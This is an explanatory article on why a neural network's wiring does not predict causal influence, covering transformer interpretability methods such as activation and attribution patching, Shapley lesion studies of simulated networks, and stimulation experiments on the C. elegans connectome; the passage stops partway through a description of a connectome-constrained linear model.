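# When a neural network's wiring does not predict its causal influence

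## Wiring, activity and causal influence

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Its wiring is the set of links that carry those signals. In a nervous system, the links are synapses, the contacts through which one nerve cell acts on another, and a map of the synapses is called a connectome. In an artificial network, the links are weights, numbers that set how much one unit's output adds to the next unit's input. Wiring shows which units can affect which others, but not which ones actually do, how strongly, or in what circumstances.

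The direct way to measure a unit's causal influence is to change its activity from outside and observe what follows. Neuroscientists do this with light or electric current. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, do it by overwriting numbers inside the model while it runs. Such experiments take a lot of work when a network has millions of units, so both fields also use measurements that need no intervention. For language models, the common ones are attention patterns, weights and Jacobians (tables of derivatives). Whether any of these can replace the experiments is an empirical question, and neuroscientists have worked on their own version of it since the 1960s.

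### Three kinds of connectivity

Neuroscientists use the word "connectivity" for three things. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two units, of which correlation is the simplest case. Effective connectivity is the influence that one unit has on another. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that reporting functional connectivity does not involve any claim about what caused the dependence.

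Correlation misleads about influence in two ways, which Laasch, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*. Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two units drives the other. Also, two units with no link between them will correlate if a third unit drives both. An animal's structural wiring changes slowly if at all, while its functional and effective connectivity can change when the animal switches from rest to a task.

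A small example shows how the concepts differ. Suppose unit A drives unit B and B drives unit C, with no direct link from A to C. A's activity is random noise. B's activity is half of A's plus random noise of its own, and C's is half of B's plus random noise of its own. All three noise sources have the same variance.

| Quantity | A to B | A to C | C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural link | yes | no | no |
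| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Direct coupling | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence over all paths | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both of the last two rows go by the name "effective connectivity" in the literature, and they disagree about A and C.

The older usage, direct coupling, goes back to George Gerstein and Donald Perkel's 1969 work on neurons recorded at the same time. At first, effective connectivity meant the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the recorded responses. It then became central to dynamic causal modelling, a method that grew from Karl Friston's work. The analyst writes down equations for how activity in a few brain regions changes over time, fits them to recordings, and takes the fitted coupling parameters as the effective connectivity. In *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI*, Friston, Kahan and colleagues (2014) write these couplings as a Jacobian, a matrix in which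 each entry gives the rate at which activity in one region changes in response to a small change in another. Each entry describes one direct link in the fitted model, which may not match the brain.

The all-path usage appears in experiments that stimulate neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated single neurons in a roundworm and recorded the others. They call the results effective connections because a signal may have reached the responding neuron by any route. A synapse count describes a single link, so it can be compared with a direct coupling. To compare synapse counts with a stimulation result, researchers must first work out what response the whole wiring diagram predicts, including the signals that travel through intermediate neurons.

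### What counts as wiring in a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts that take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. In the notation of a recent survey, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, somewhat simplified and with rescaling steps left out:

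x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that each head does two separable jobs. Two of its weight matrices, the query and key matrices, determine where it reads: the head scores every earlier position, and its own, for relevance to the current one, and turns the scores into shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention pattern. Two other matrices, the value and output matrices, determine what the head copies from the positions it reads. The output at position i is

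output_i = Σ_j A_ij · (W_O W_V x_j)

where A_ij is the share that position i gives to position j. The separation has a consequence for anyone who looks only at patterns. A head may give 90% of its attention to one token and still contribute almost nothing, because the product W_O W_V maps that token's vector to something close to zero.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the residual stream's size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

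Every component in a transformer adds its output to the same stream, and every later component takes input from it, so nearly every component is linked to all the later ones. A wiring diagram therefore needs to show the strengths of the links, because their presence or absence gives almost no information. Elhage and colleagues define the virtual weight between two components as the matrix that writes the first one's output multiplied by the matrix that reads the second one's input. A single head uses a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of as many as tens of thousands. Two heads can use parts that do not overlap, which makes the virtual weight between them zero even though both are attached to the same stream.

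An attention pattern gives the share that a head draws from each position in one particular text. A single run of the model produces the patterns for all heads. The patterns do not show what a head copied or whether any later layer used it.

Weights are the same for every input, and a researcher can inspect them without running the model. A virtual weight measures how strongly a later component would pick up a signal if an earlier component sent it. The weights alone do not show whether the earlier component ever sends that signal on the kind of text the model processes, because that depends on the model's activity.

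A Jacobian is again local to one input. It holds the partial derivatives of later activations with respect to earlier ones, which measure how much a later activation changes per unit of very small change in an earlier one. When a researcher computes it through the whole stretch of network between two components, it sums the effects along all the paths between them. It is also exact, whereas the Jacobian of dynamic causal modelling is estimated from data and its entries are direct couplings. Because the derivatives describe very small changes, they may poorly predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a head altogether.

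### Setting a unit instead of watching it

Arguments about causes in brain data often mix two ideas that Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011) distinguish in *Effective connectivity*. Temporal precedence means that the past of A helps to predict the future of B, while physical influence means that changing A changes B. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues point out that fixing a unit's activity removes every other influence on that unit. Setting A to a high value therefore rules out the possibility that whatever raised A also raised B, which merely observing high activity in A does not.

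The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x), "set X to x from outside". McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply it to transformers. Ordinarily the model computes each activation from the activations that feed into it. Under do(Z = z′) a constant, z′, replaces that computation for Z. The links into Z no longer matter, and everything after Z runs as usual on the new value. The total effect of the change on some later quantity Y, for a given input, is

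total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z))

where z is the value that Z would have had anyway. For the direct effect, the experimenter sets Z to z′ and also holds every other variable at the value it had in the undisturbed run, so that the change can reach Y only along the single link from Z. In the chain of three units, raising A by one has a total effect of 0.25 on C and a direct effect of zero. In a transformer, only components at the token position where the prediction is made can have a direct effect on that prediction. Anything at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head first.

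An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a set of texts, or to its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. They generally prefer values from another input, which tend to keep the model closer to states that occur in normal use.

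Researchers usually check the readings that take little compute against activation patching, an experiment that replaces activations with values from a chosen second text. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with factual recall, asking which parts of a model lead it to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing the activation of one component, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

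The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. The two sentences about landmarks share a language and grammar, so components that handle either show no effect. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would find where the model represents the language. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

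Ordinary patching measures total effects, because a changed activation reaches everything downstream. Researchers isolate one link with path patching, in which the changed value reaches a single chosen receiver while all other components get the original. Suppose components A and B both affect the output, and B takes input from A. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B merely boosts or dampens the signal. Path patching can distinguish these cases, whereas patching whole components gives the same result in both.

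### The price of an intervention

Every intervention needs its own forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads each has 5,120 heads, so ablating them one at a time takes 5,120 forward passes per prompt, which is feasible. Mapping which heads influence which other heads requires testing pairs. There are about 12.9 million pairs, excluding heads in the same layer, which work in parallel and cannot affect one another. With one forward pass for each pair and each prompt, 100 prompts require about 1.3 billion passes.

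The problem is worse for smaller components because there are more of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treated each MLP neuron at each token position as a separate target. They counted 2.7 billion targets for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

Gradients avoid this multiplication. A backward pass starts from one number at the output, such as the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", and applies the chain rule back through the network. It yields the derivative of that number with respect to the output of every head at once. Attribution patching turns these derivatives into estimates of what activation patching would find:

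estimated effect = gradient · (a′ − a)

Here a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the second prompt. Scoring every component takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives the corresponding formula for links, which also takes three passes. With k components and n prompts, the number of passes grows with n × k for patching but only with n for the gradient estimate (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025).

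Attribution patching saves computation by estimating the effects of interventions instead of measuring them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimates can be far from the measured effects, and that verifying all of them removes the saving. According to Zhang and Wang (2026) in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the usual compromise is to screen widely with the approximation and use real interventions only on a short list. Kramár and colleagues, for example, rank components by estimated effect and patch them in descending order. This catches false alarms but is much less likely to catch a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero, because that component may never be checked. The accuracy of the approximation therefore still limits what the procedure can find.

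Attention patterns and weights take even less compute to obtain, since attention patterns need one forward pass and weights need none. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* recommends ranking by the size of these values only as a first screen, because a later layer may cancel a strong signal before it affects the output.

### Incomplete and complete wiring

Neuroscience and the study of language models share this problem, but they start from very different maps of the wiring. A connectome records which neurons touch and often how many synapses they share. Randi and colleagues list what it omits or leaves ambiguous. Anatomy does not always show a connection's strength or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). Starburst amacrine cells, for instance, release both acetylcholine and GABA, which commonly have opposite effects. In the worm, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron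 AIY through glutamate, yet it excites AIY through a peptide. Anatomy also does not show the timescale of signalling or the effects of modulating chemicals, which strengthen some connections and silence others from one moment to the next. Some signals bypass synapses and diffuse through the fluid between cells. When the effects of stimulation differ from what a connectome predicts, something missing from the connectome could always be the explanation.

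A language model has no such hidden chemistry. Its weights give the exact sign and strength of every connection, and its program specifies the order of operations. McGrath and colleagues call this almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis, because the experimenter knows the causal model with certainty, can read all variables at once, and can intervene as often as the budget allows. But the experimenter doesn't know what the variables mean. A worm's neuron is a natural unit with a name and a known position, while the right unit in a language model may be a head, a neuron or a direction in the residual stream that doesn't belong to any single component.

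Because all of a neural network's weights are known, an undiscovered connection cannot explain why a strong virtual weight or a concentrated attention pattern has no measurable effect, as an undiscovered synapse might in a brain. The effect of an intervention is computed in full from the weights and the input, while a virtual weight or an attention pattern captures only part of that computation. The explanation must lie in the part left out, such as a second path that cancels the first.

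## Simulated networks in which the wiring is fully known

Simulated networks, like language models, have no undiscovered links. Four networks small enough to work out by hand show how a unit's influence can still differ from what you would predict from the weight of its link.

### Four networks worked by hand

The table compares three measures of unit A's influence on a target unit, which is B in the recurrent network and Y in the others. ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

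| Network | State | Weight of direct link | Effect of a small push to A, per unit | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: B = 0.9A, Y = A − 1.1B | A = 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Recurrence: A and B drive each other with weight 0.9 | outside input of 1 to A | 0.9 | 4.74 | −4.74 |
| Gating: Y = ReLU(5A − 10 + G) | A = 1, G = 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gating: same network | A = 1, G = 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
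| Backup: Y = A + ReLU(1 − A) | A = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the cancellation network, A affects Y by two routes. The direct link contributes 1 per unit of A, and the route through B contributes 0.9 × −1.1 = −0.99, so the total effect is 0.01. All three links would rank near the top by size. Removing B alone raises Y from 0.01 to 1. B therefore has a large effect on Y while A has almost none, although their direct weights on Y are nearly the same size.

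A recurrent network contains loops, so a signal can return to the unit it came from. Suppose the network is linear, with activities x, a weight matrix W and outside inputs u. It settles where x = Wx + u, which gives

x = (I − W)⁻¹ u

where I is the identity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the total effect on unit i of one extra unit of input to unit j. The inverse also equals the sum I + W + W² + W³ + …, in which W covers single links, W² covers routes of two links, and so on. The sum converges if the spectral radius of W (its largest eigenvalue in absolute size) is below one. For the earlier chain of three units, the formula returns the 0.25 that A has on C without any link between them.

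When two units drive each other with weight w, the signal from A reaches B directly with strength w, again after a round trip with strength w³, then w⁵, and so on. The total is w / (1 − w²). Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore increases the total effect about sevenfold, from 0.67 to 4.74. The effect also depends on the kind of intervention. Adding input to A leaves the loop running. Clamping A at a fixed value stops B from affecting A, so with a weight of 0.9, B changes by only 0.9 for each unit change in A.

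In the gating network, A has no effect until the sum inside the ReLU is above zero. With G at 0, moving A from 0 to 1 raises that sum from −10 to −5, and Y stays at zero. With G at 10, the same move raises Y by 5. The weight is 5 in both cases, so predicting A's effect also requires knowing G, which another part of the network may set differently for each input. A derivative takes G into account, but it can miss effects just below the threshold, a problem researchers call saturation. At G = 9 and A = 0, the derivative is zero, although raising A to 1 would add 4 to Y.

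In the backup network, the error runs in the opposite direction. At A = 1.2 the ReLU term is zero and Y equals A, so both the weight and the derivative are 1. Based on the derivative, removing A should lower Y by 1.2. But removing A also raises the ReLU term to 1, so Y falls only from 1.2 to 1. A supplied all of Y's value in the undisturbed run, so the small drop does not show that A contributed little. A similar effect in language models, called self-repair, occurs when later components compensate for an ablated one.

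### Removing units in combination

If two units can each do the same job, both look dispensable to an experimenter who removes one unit at a time. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan and colleagues, 2004) proposed a remedy called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. It uses the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. The players are the units, and the payoff is some measure of the network's output.

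The calculation starts with a random ordering of the units and a network in which all of them are lesioned. The experimenter restores the units one by one in that order and notes how much the output changes as each comes back. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orderings:

φ_i = average over orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of units that come before unit i in the ordering, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are intact.

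Two units might each produce an output of 10 alone and still produce only 10 together. Removing either one changes nothing, so single lesions give both a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, the unit restored first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Each unit is first in half of the orderings, so each averages 5, and the scores add up to the output of the intact network. An exact calculation for N units requires testing 2^N combinations of lesions, which is more than 68 billion for 36 units, so in practice researchers sample the orderings.

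Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two kinds of lesioning in a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network, which scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Cutting a connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Yet removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

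A small circuit explains this result. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron drives it strongly, and an inhibitory link from neuron 0 to itself suppresses it. Without the self-link, the agent chooses to do nothing too often and stops playing properly. Cutting the input neuron's link to neuron 0 as well restores the score. Cutting the input link alone changes nothing, because neuron 0 is already suppressed. The effect of this strong input link therefore depends on whether the self-link is intact. The Shapley analysis, with 1,000 sampled orderings, ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron. It gave the input neuron a negative value because that neuron's signal lowers performance in any version of the network that lacks the self-link.

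It may be fairer to say that single lesions and Shapley values measure different things than to call the single-lesion results biased, as Fakhar and Hilgetag do. Removing only neuron 0 leaves the score unchanged, so the single lesion correctly shows what the intact network would lose. A Shapley value averages over many damaged networks, most of which never occur in normal operation. It is better at finding units whose role is hidden by a backup or a rival, but it does not predict the result of any particular lesion or, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge, explain what a unit computes.

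### The same links under two tunings

The most direct comparison of wiring with influence used echo state networks. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose internal units, called the reservoir, have sparse random connections. Training adjusts only the readout, a final layer that combines the units' activities into an output. Before training, the designer multiplies all the reservoir's weights by the same factor to bring the spectral radius below one. According to *Stability analysis of chaotic systems from data* (2022), this makes the reservoir's state independent of its starting point. These networks suit a study of wiring because training takes little compute and leaves the reservoir's connections unchanged.

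In *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag (2022) gave the reservoir a structure inspired by biological networks. They first used Shapley lesions to score each node's contribution to the network's output, then used the same method to measure each node's influence on every other node in the reservoir. This produced a full map of influence over all paths, which they could compare with the map of links.

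In a well-tuned network, the nodes influenced one another largely regardless of the links between them. In a network with the same topology but poorly chosen parameters, influence followed the links. The two networks would have the same wiring diagram, but it would be a good guide to influence only in the poorly tuned one.

The chain from A to B to C shows how this could happen. If both weights are 0.1, A's influence is 0.1 on B and 0.01 on C, a tenfold difference. If both weights are 0.9, A's influence is 0.9 on B and 0.81 on C, so A affects C almost as much as B even though no link joins A to C. Increasing all the weights together gives long routes a larger share of the total influence. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag likewise divide influence into a direct part, which relies on the links, and an indirect part, which passes through other nodes. They suggest that the indirect part may be crucial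 to good performance, but this remains a conjecture because changing a network's parameters alters much more than the balance between direct and indirect influence.

A talk abstract on this work, ICNS Hamburg's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, adds that every node could influence other nodes even though the network was sparse. The researchers therefore learned nothing useful about how the network worked from showing that one node affected another, and had to measure how strong each influence was.

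The Shapley lesions measure influence over all paths, so in any network with many loops, some mismatch with the weights of single links follows from the arithmetic of (I − W)⁻¹. The informative result is how large the mismatch became in the network that worked well.

### Activity is a poor guide too

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, tested whether a unit's activity, which the weights leave out, reveals what the unit contributes to the output. They trained an echo state network of 36 units to continue a chaotic signal and then let it run on its own. This time they calculated each unit's Shapley value at every time step. Each unit thus had an activity curve and a contribution curve, and the 36 contribution curves added up exactly to the network's output.

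A unit's activity was a poor indicator of its contribution, although the researchers had expected the contribution to be only a somewhat distorted version of the activity. The activity and contribution curves were positively correlated for some units, negatively correlated for others and uncorrelated for the rest. Three units with very similar activity made very different contributions. Unit 32 made a considerable contribution even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, which looks inactive on a plot.

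The readout weights explain part of this. The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but a great deal in contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. Activity and outgoing weight together are therefore more informative than either alone. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies a related idea by defining a unit's contribution as a combination of its sensitivity to the input and its effect on the output.

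Even so, multiplying activity by the readout weight gives only the direct effect. Removing a unit also changes what the other units in the reservoir do, and Fakhar and colleagues attribute the rest of the mismatch to these nonlinear interactions. They illustrate this with 30 sine waves that feed into one artificial neuron. If the neuron adds the waves, each wave's contribution is the wave itself. If it doubles the sum, each contribution doubles. If it passes the sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, each contribution is distorted in a way that can't be predicted from that wave alone. Adding 1 to a total of 0 raises the output of tanh by 0.76, whereas adding 1 to a total of 2 raises it by only 0.03. The effect of a unit's activity therefore depends on what the other units are doing at that moment.

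In their preprint, *When Neural Activity Fails to Reveal Causal Contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2023) explain that they retrained the readout after each lesion because even small lesions otherwise left the network unable to function. The measured contributions therefore partly reflect how well a newly trained readout could perform without a unit, which is different from how much the original network relied on it. They argue that retraining did not create the link between readout weights and contributions, since the pattern reappeared in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. But those repetitions check the random sampling of lesions, and a bias from retraining could be present in all of them.

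The same team saw a mismatch between activity and contribution in a network of 100 units that generates sine waves of adjustable frequency. Its best spectral radius was 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the network that predicts the chaotic signal. A well-tuned network therefore does not always have strong recurrence, and the finding that links do not predict influence in a well-tuned network may not hold for every task.

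### Computing influence and reading it off the links

Influence can be computed from the weights of a fully specified network, and the simulation studies did so by running the network with and without each lesion. But treating each weight on its own as a measure of how much one unit affects the other does not work.

Running the network for every intervention saves no work, because it amounts to doing all the experiments. Saving work requires a formula that uses all the weights at once. For a linear network, inverting a single matrix gives every total effect. A nonlinear network has no equivalent formula that holds for all inputs, as the gating example shows, but an approximate one may still work well.

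*A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) tested several such formulas on a simulated human brain. The simulation linked 219 regions of the cortex, each a simple linear unit, with connection strengths averaged over brain scans of 70 people. The researchers used about 480 million simulated lesions to measure every region's influence on every other by the Shapley method, then tried to predict the results from the connection strengths alone. Communicability, which adds up all paths and steeply discounts the longer ones, accounted for 88% of the variance in influence. A formula from a spatial autoregressive model, which discounts long paths less steeply and builds on the same kind of inverse as (I − W)⁻¹, accounted for 99.7% after the researchers fitted one parameter.

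These predictions did not depend much on the units being linear. When the researchers passed each region's input through tanh, the new map of influence shared 98% of its variance with the old one. Fakhar (2024) concludes in *A Game-theoretical Framework for Causal Inference*, a thesis that covers this line of work, that structure largely defines the total influence of one node on another. This is compatible with the echo state result because "structure" here means all the weights, with all paths added up, while the echo state result concerns whether influence follows the individual links.

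In the simulated brain, the strength of a direct link was a fairly good guide to influence, with a correlation of 0.95 among directly connected regions. The main exceptions were weak long-distance links between highly connected regions, which influenced each other far more than those links would suggest because signals also travelled along many parallel routes. The correlation excludes pairs with no direct link, for which single weights would predict no influence even though lesions often revealed some. When the researchers made signals fade more slowly along each path in the autoregressive model, influence drifted further from the strength of the direct links, as it does in the chain when the weights increase.

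The same formulas did much worse on the mouse brain, which the researchers represented as 112 regions with one-way connections. The best formula had a correlation of only 0.21 with the measured influence, compared with 0.92 on a map of 29 macaque regions. The study did not determine why, but possible reasons include the network's size, density and distribution of weights. Lesion simulations still measured the influences in the mouse network, and only a comparison with those measurements revealed that the formulas had failed.

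Two features of the simulated human brain also made influence easier to predict from its links. All its connection strengths were zero or positive, so two routes could never cancel as they do in the network where B = 0.9A. All its regions followed the same equation, and the researchers expect links to predict influence less well in models whose regions differ. Language models have weights of both signs, and their attention heads and MLPs process signals differently, so the correlation of 0.95 gives little reason to rely on single weights to predict influence in them.

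## Stimulating neurons in animals whose wiring is mapped

Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond, so one set of neurons can work as several different circuits. A connectome leaves them out. A well-known example is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements. Randi and colleagues compare the wiring to a menu of possible circuits, with neuromodulators determining which one is active.

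The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, allows a much larger comparison between wiring and influence. Biologists published a map of its synapses in 1986. Many expected the map to show how signals travel through the worm's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a 2025 news report. But in 2021 a team that could identify individual neurons in whole-brain recordings found no correlation between the wiring and the activity. Such recordings reveal relations only among neurons that happen to be active. Andrew Leifer of Princeton University told the Simons Foundation (2022) that in every circuit his group explored, the connectome suggested possible mechanisms, but the flow of information was much harder to observe. The group decided to stimulate the neurons one at a time and record the others.

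### The signal propagation atlas

Randi and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons carry a protein that makes them respond to light, an indicator that glows more brightly when they are active, and coloured markers that help to identify them. Every 30 seconds, a laser stimulated one neuron, mostly chosen at random, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded activity in the rest of the head. The laser spot was about the size of a neuron, and the targeted neuron did not respond when the researchers moved the spot 4 micrometres above or below it.

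They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They measured each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times. They counted a trial only if the stimulated neuron itself became active, because otherwise a lack of response in the other neurons would be uninformative.

When a neuron does not respond, either no signal reached it or noise hid the response. The researchers therefore used two separate tests. They called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron's activity after stimulation of the first differed reliably from its activity in recordings without stimulation. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the accepted pairs would be false alarms. They called a pair functionally non-connected only if they had positive evidence that the second neuron's activity in the two conditions matched to within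 1.2 standard deviations. They acknowledge that this margin is arbitrary. A large fraction of pairs passed neither test.

In total, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the test for connection. Many of the other 94% were undecided, so the atlas gives a lower bound on how many neurons influence one another. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably also an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active, and the worms had very little spontaneous activity under the lighting used for the atlas.

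Much of the atlas matched the anatomy. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons without one, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route through the wiring grew longer. Most worm neurons come in left and right pairs with similar wiring, and the two neurons in such a pair were eight times more likely to be functionally connected than two chosen at random. Individual predictions also held. The neuron SAADL releases acetylcholine, which often excites its targets, but its target OLLR has an acetylcholine receptor that should make the effect inhibitory, and stimulating SAADL did inhibit OLLR.

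Other results did not follow simply from the wiring. Functionally connected neurons were on average 2.1 synapses apart by the shortest route, so many signals either passed through intermediate neurons or travelled by some other means. More surprisingly, a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse met the test for having no functional connection.

This second result may be partly due to how broadly Randi and colleagues defined wiring. They counted two neurons as wired if a single synaptic contact between them appeared in any of four worms' connectomes, so some of these links may be weak or missing in most animals. A strong link can also have no effect at a given moment, as in the gating network, and stimulating one neuron at a time in quiet worms would miss such links.

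### Predicting responses from the wiring

Randi and colleagues simulated the whole wiring diagram, including its indirect routes, to get predictions they could compare with the atlas. They based the strength of each connection on synapse counts and its sign on gene expression, treating ambiguous cases as excitatory. They used values common in worm models for the neurons' timescales and other properties. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and recorded how strongly the others responded.

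Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses. But agreement across all pairs was poor. R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average measured response for every pair would have given smaller errors. Some neurons responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response.

Wrong signs and strengths could explain such a failure even if the map of links were right. Randi and colleagues tested this by fitting the signs and strengths to the measured responses while allowing only links found in the connectome. Agreement with the measured responses improved but remained poor.

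The researchers also tested whether the atlas could predict the correlations between neurons' spontaneous activity, which they recorded separately in worms without the light-sensitive protein. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, and the anatomy-based simulation did somewhat better because it includes indirect routes. The measured responses gave the best predictions. For each pair of neurons, the researchers had fitted a function that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's, including the delay, and they used these functions to simulate activity spreading from a few active neurons. Starting from six well-chosen neurons worked much better than starting from all of them. Selecting the neurons for the best result gives the method some flexibility, but the anatomy-based simulation had the same option and worked best when all the neurons were driven.

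The researchers describe several limits. Their worms were immobilised for the recordings, and even when free to move they crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so signals may travel differently in a healthy animal. Responses varied between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign. The simulation's assumptions about timescales and nonlinearities may also be wrong, which would make the anatomy look less informative than it is. Such errors would not affect the finding that some wired pairs passed the test for non-connection, because that test did not use the simulation.

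The mismatch extends to the large-scale organisation of the network. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) divided the 188 head neurons into groups with similar connections, which gave 20 groups using the wiring and six using the atlas. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the overlap expected by chance, the similarity between the two groupings was 0.105. They matched most clearly in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

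The best-connected neurons also differed. Of the 16 hubs in the atlas, only two, AVEL and AVER, were also hubs in the wiring diagram. The number of connections a neuron had in one network correlated at just 0.22 with its number in the other. Uneven sampling affects this comparison, because neurons that the experiment observed more often also had more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71). Dvali and colleagues argue that the hubs have more connections than uneven sampling can explain.

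These differences do not show that signals travel outside the wiring. Dvali and colleagues compared a map of direct links with a map of influence over all paths, and these can differ even when every signal follows a link, as in the well-tuned echo state network. To find out whether the wiring can account for the measured responses, researchers need to either block the other routes signals could take or find connection weights with which the wiring reproduces the responses.

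### Signals that bypass the synapses

Extrasynaptic signalling is communication between neurons outside their synapses. Dense-core vesicles, which are small packets inside the cell, release neuropeptides and other transmitters that can act on any neuron they reach that has a suitable receptor. Biologists have mainly associated these signals with changes in how excitable neurons are over a longer timescale than a single response.

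Randi and colleagues tested its role in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts release from dense-core vesicles. Many functional connections survived, as expected if synapses carry most signals. But a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in worms without the mutation, and the responses matched the anatomy-based simulation somewhat better, though still poorly.

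The neuron RID is the most detailed example. It has few, weak outgoing synapses, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, responded strongly in worms without the mutation but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons cross two or three synapses and depend on single contacts that appear in only one of the four connectomes. Such routes seem unlikely to carry a strong, repeatable signal.

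To find more cases, the researchers looked for pairs that passed the test for connection in worms without the mutation and the test for non-connection in the mutants. The second test was needed because there were fewer recordings from the mutants, so a pair could fail the test for connection for lack of data. Fifty-three pairs met both conditions. In one of them, the signal goes from M3L to URYVL, neurons with no synapse between them. Most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, and their signals took about as long as those of other functional connections, in some cases less than a second.

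The true number could be higher, because the screen would miss pairs that communicate through both synapses and peptides, since these would keep part of their response in the mutants. It could also be lower, because a peptide might only keep a synaptic route working rather than carry the signal itself, and removing it would still abolish the response. The evidence is stronger for pairs like RID and URX, which have hardly any synaptic route between them.

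### A model with weights only at synapses

Leifer's group later used the same stimulation data to argue that the wiring explains much more than the first comparison suggested. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a linear model of the worm's brain. In outline, it has the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t) + noise

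where x(t) lists the neurons' activities at time t and u(t) is the stimulation. For two different neurons i and j, the weight A_ij can be nonzero only if the connectome has a synapse from j to i. The data determine its size and sign.

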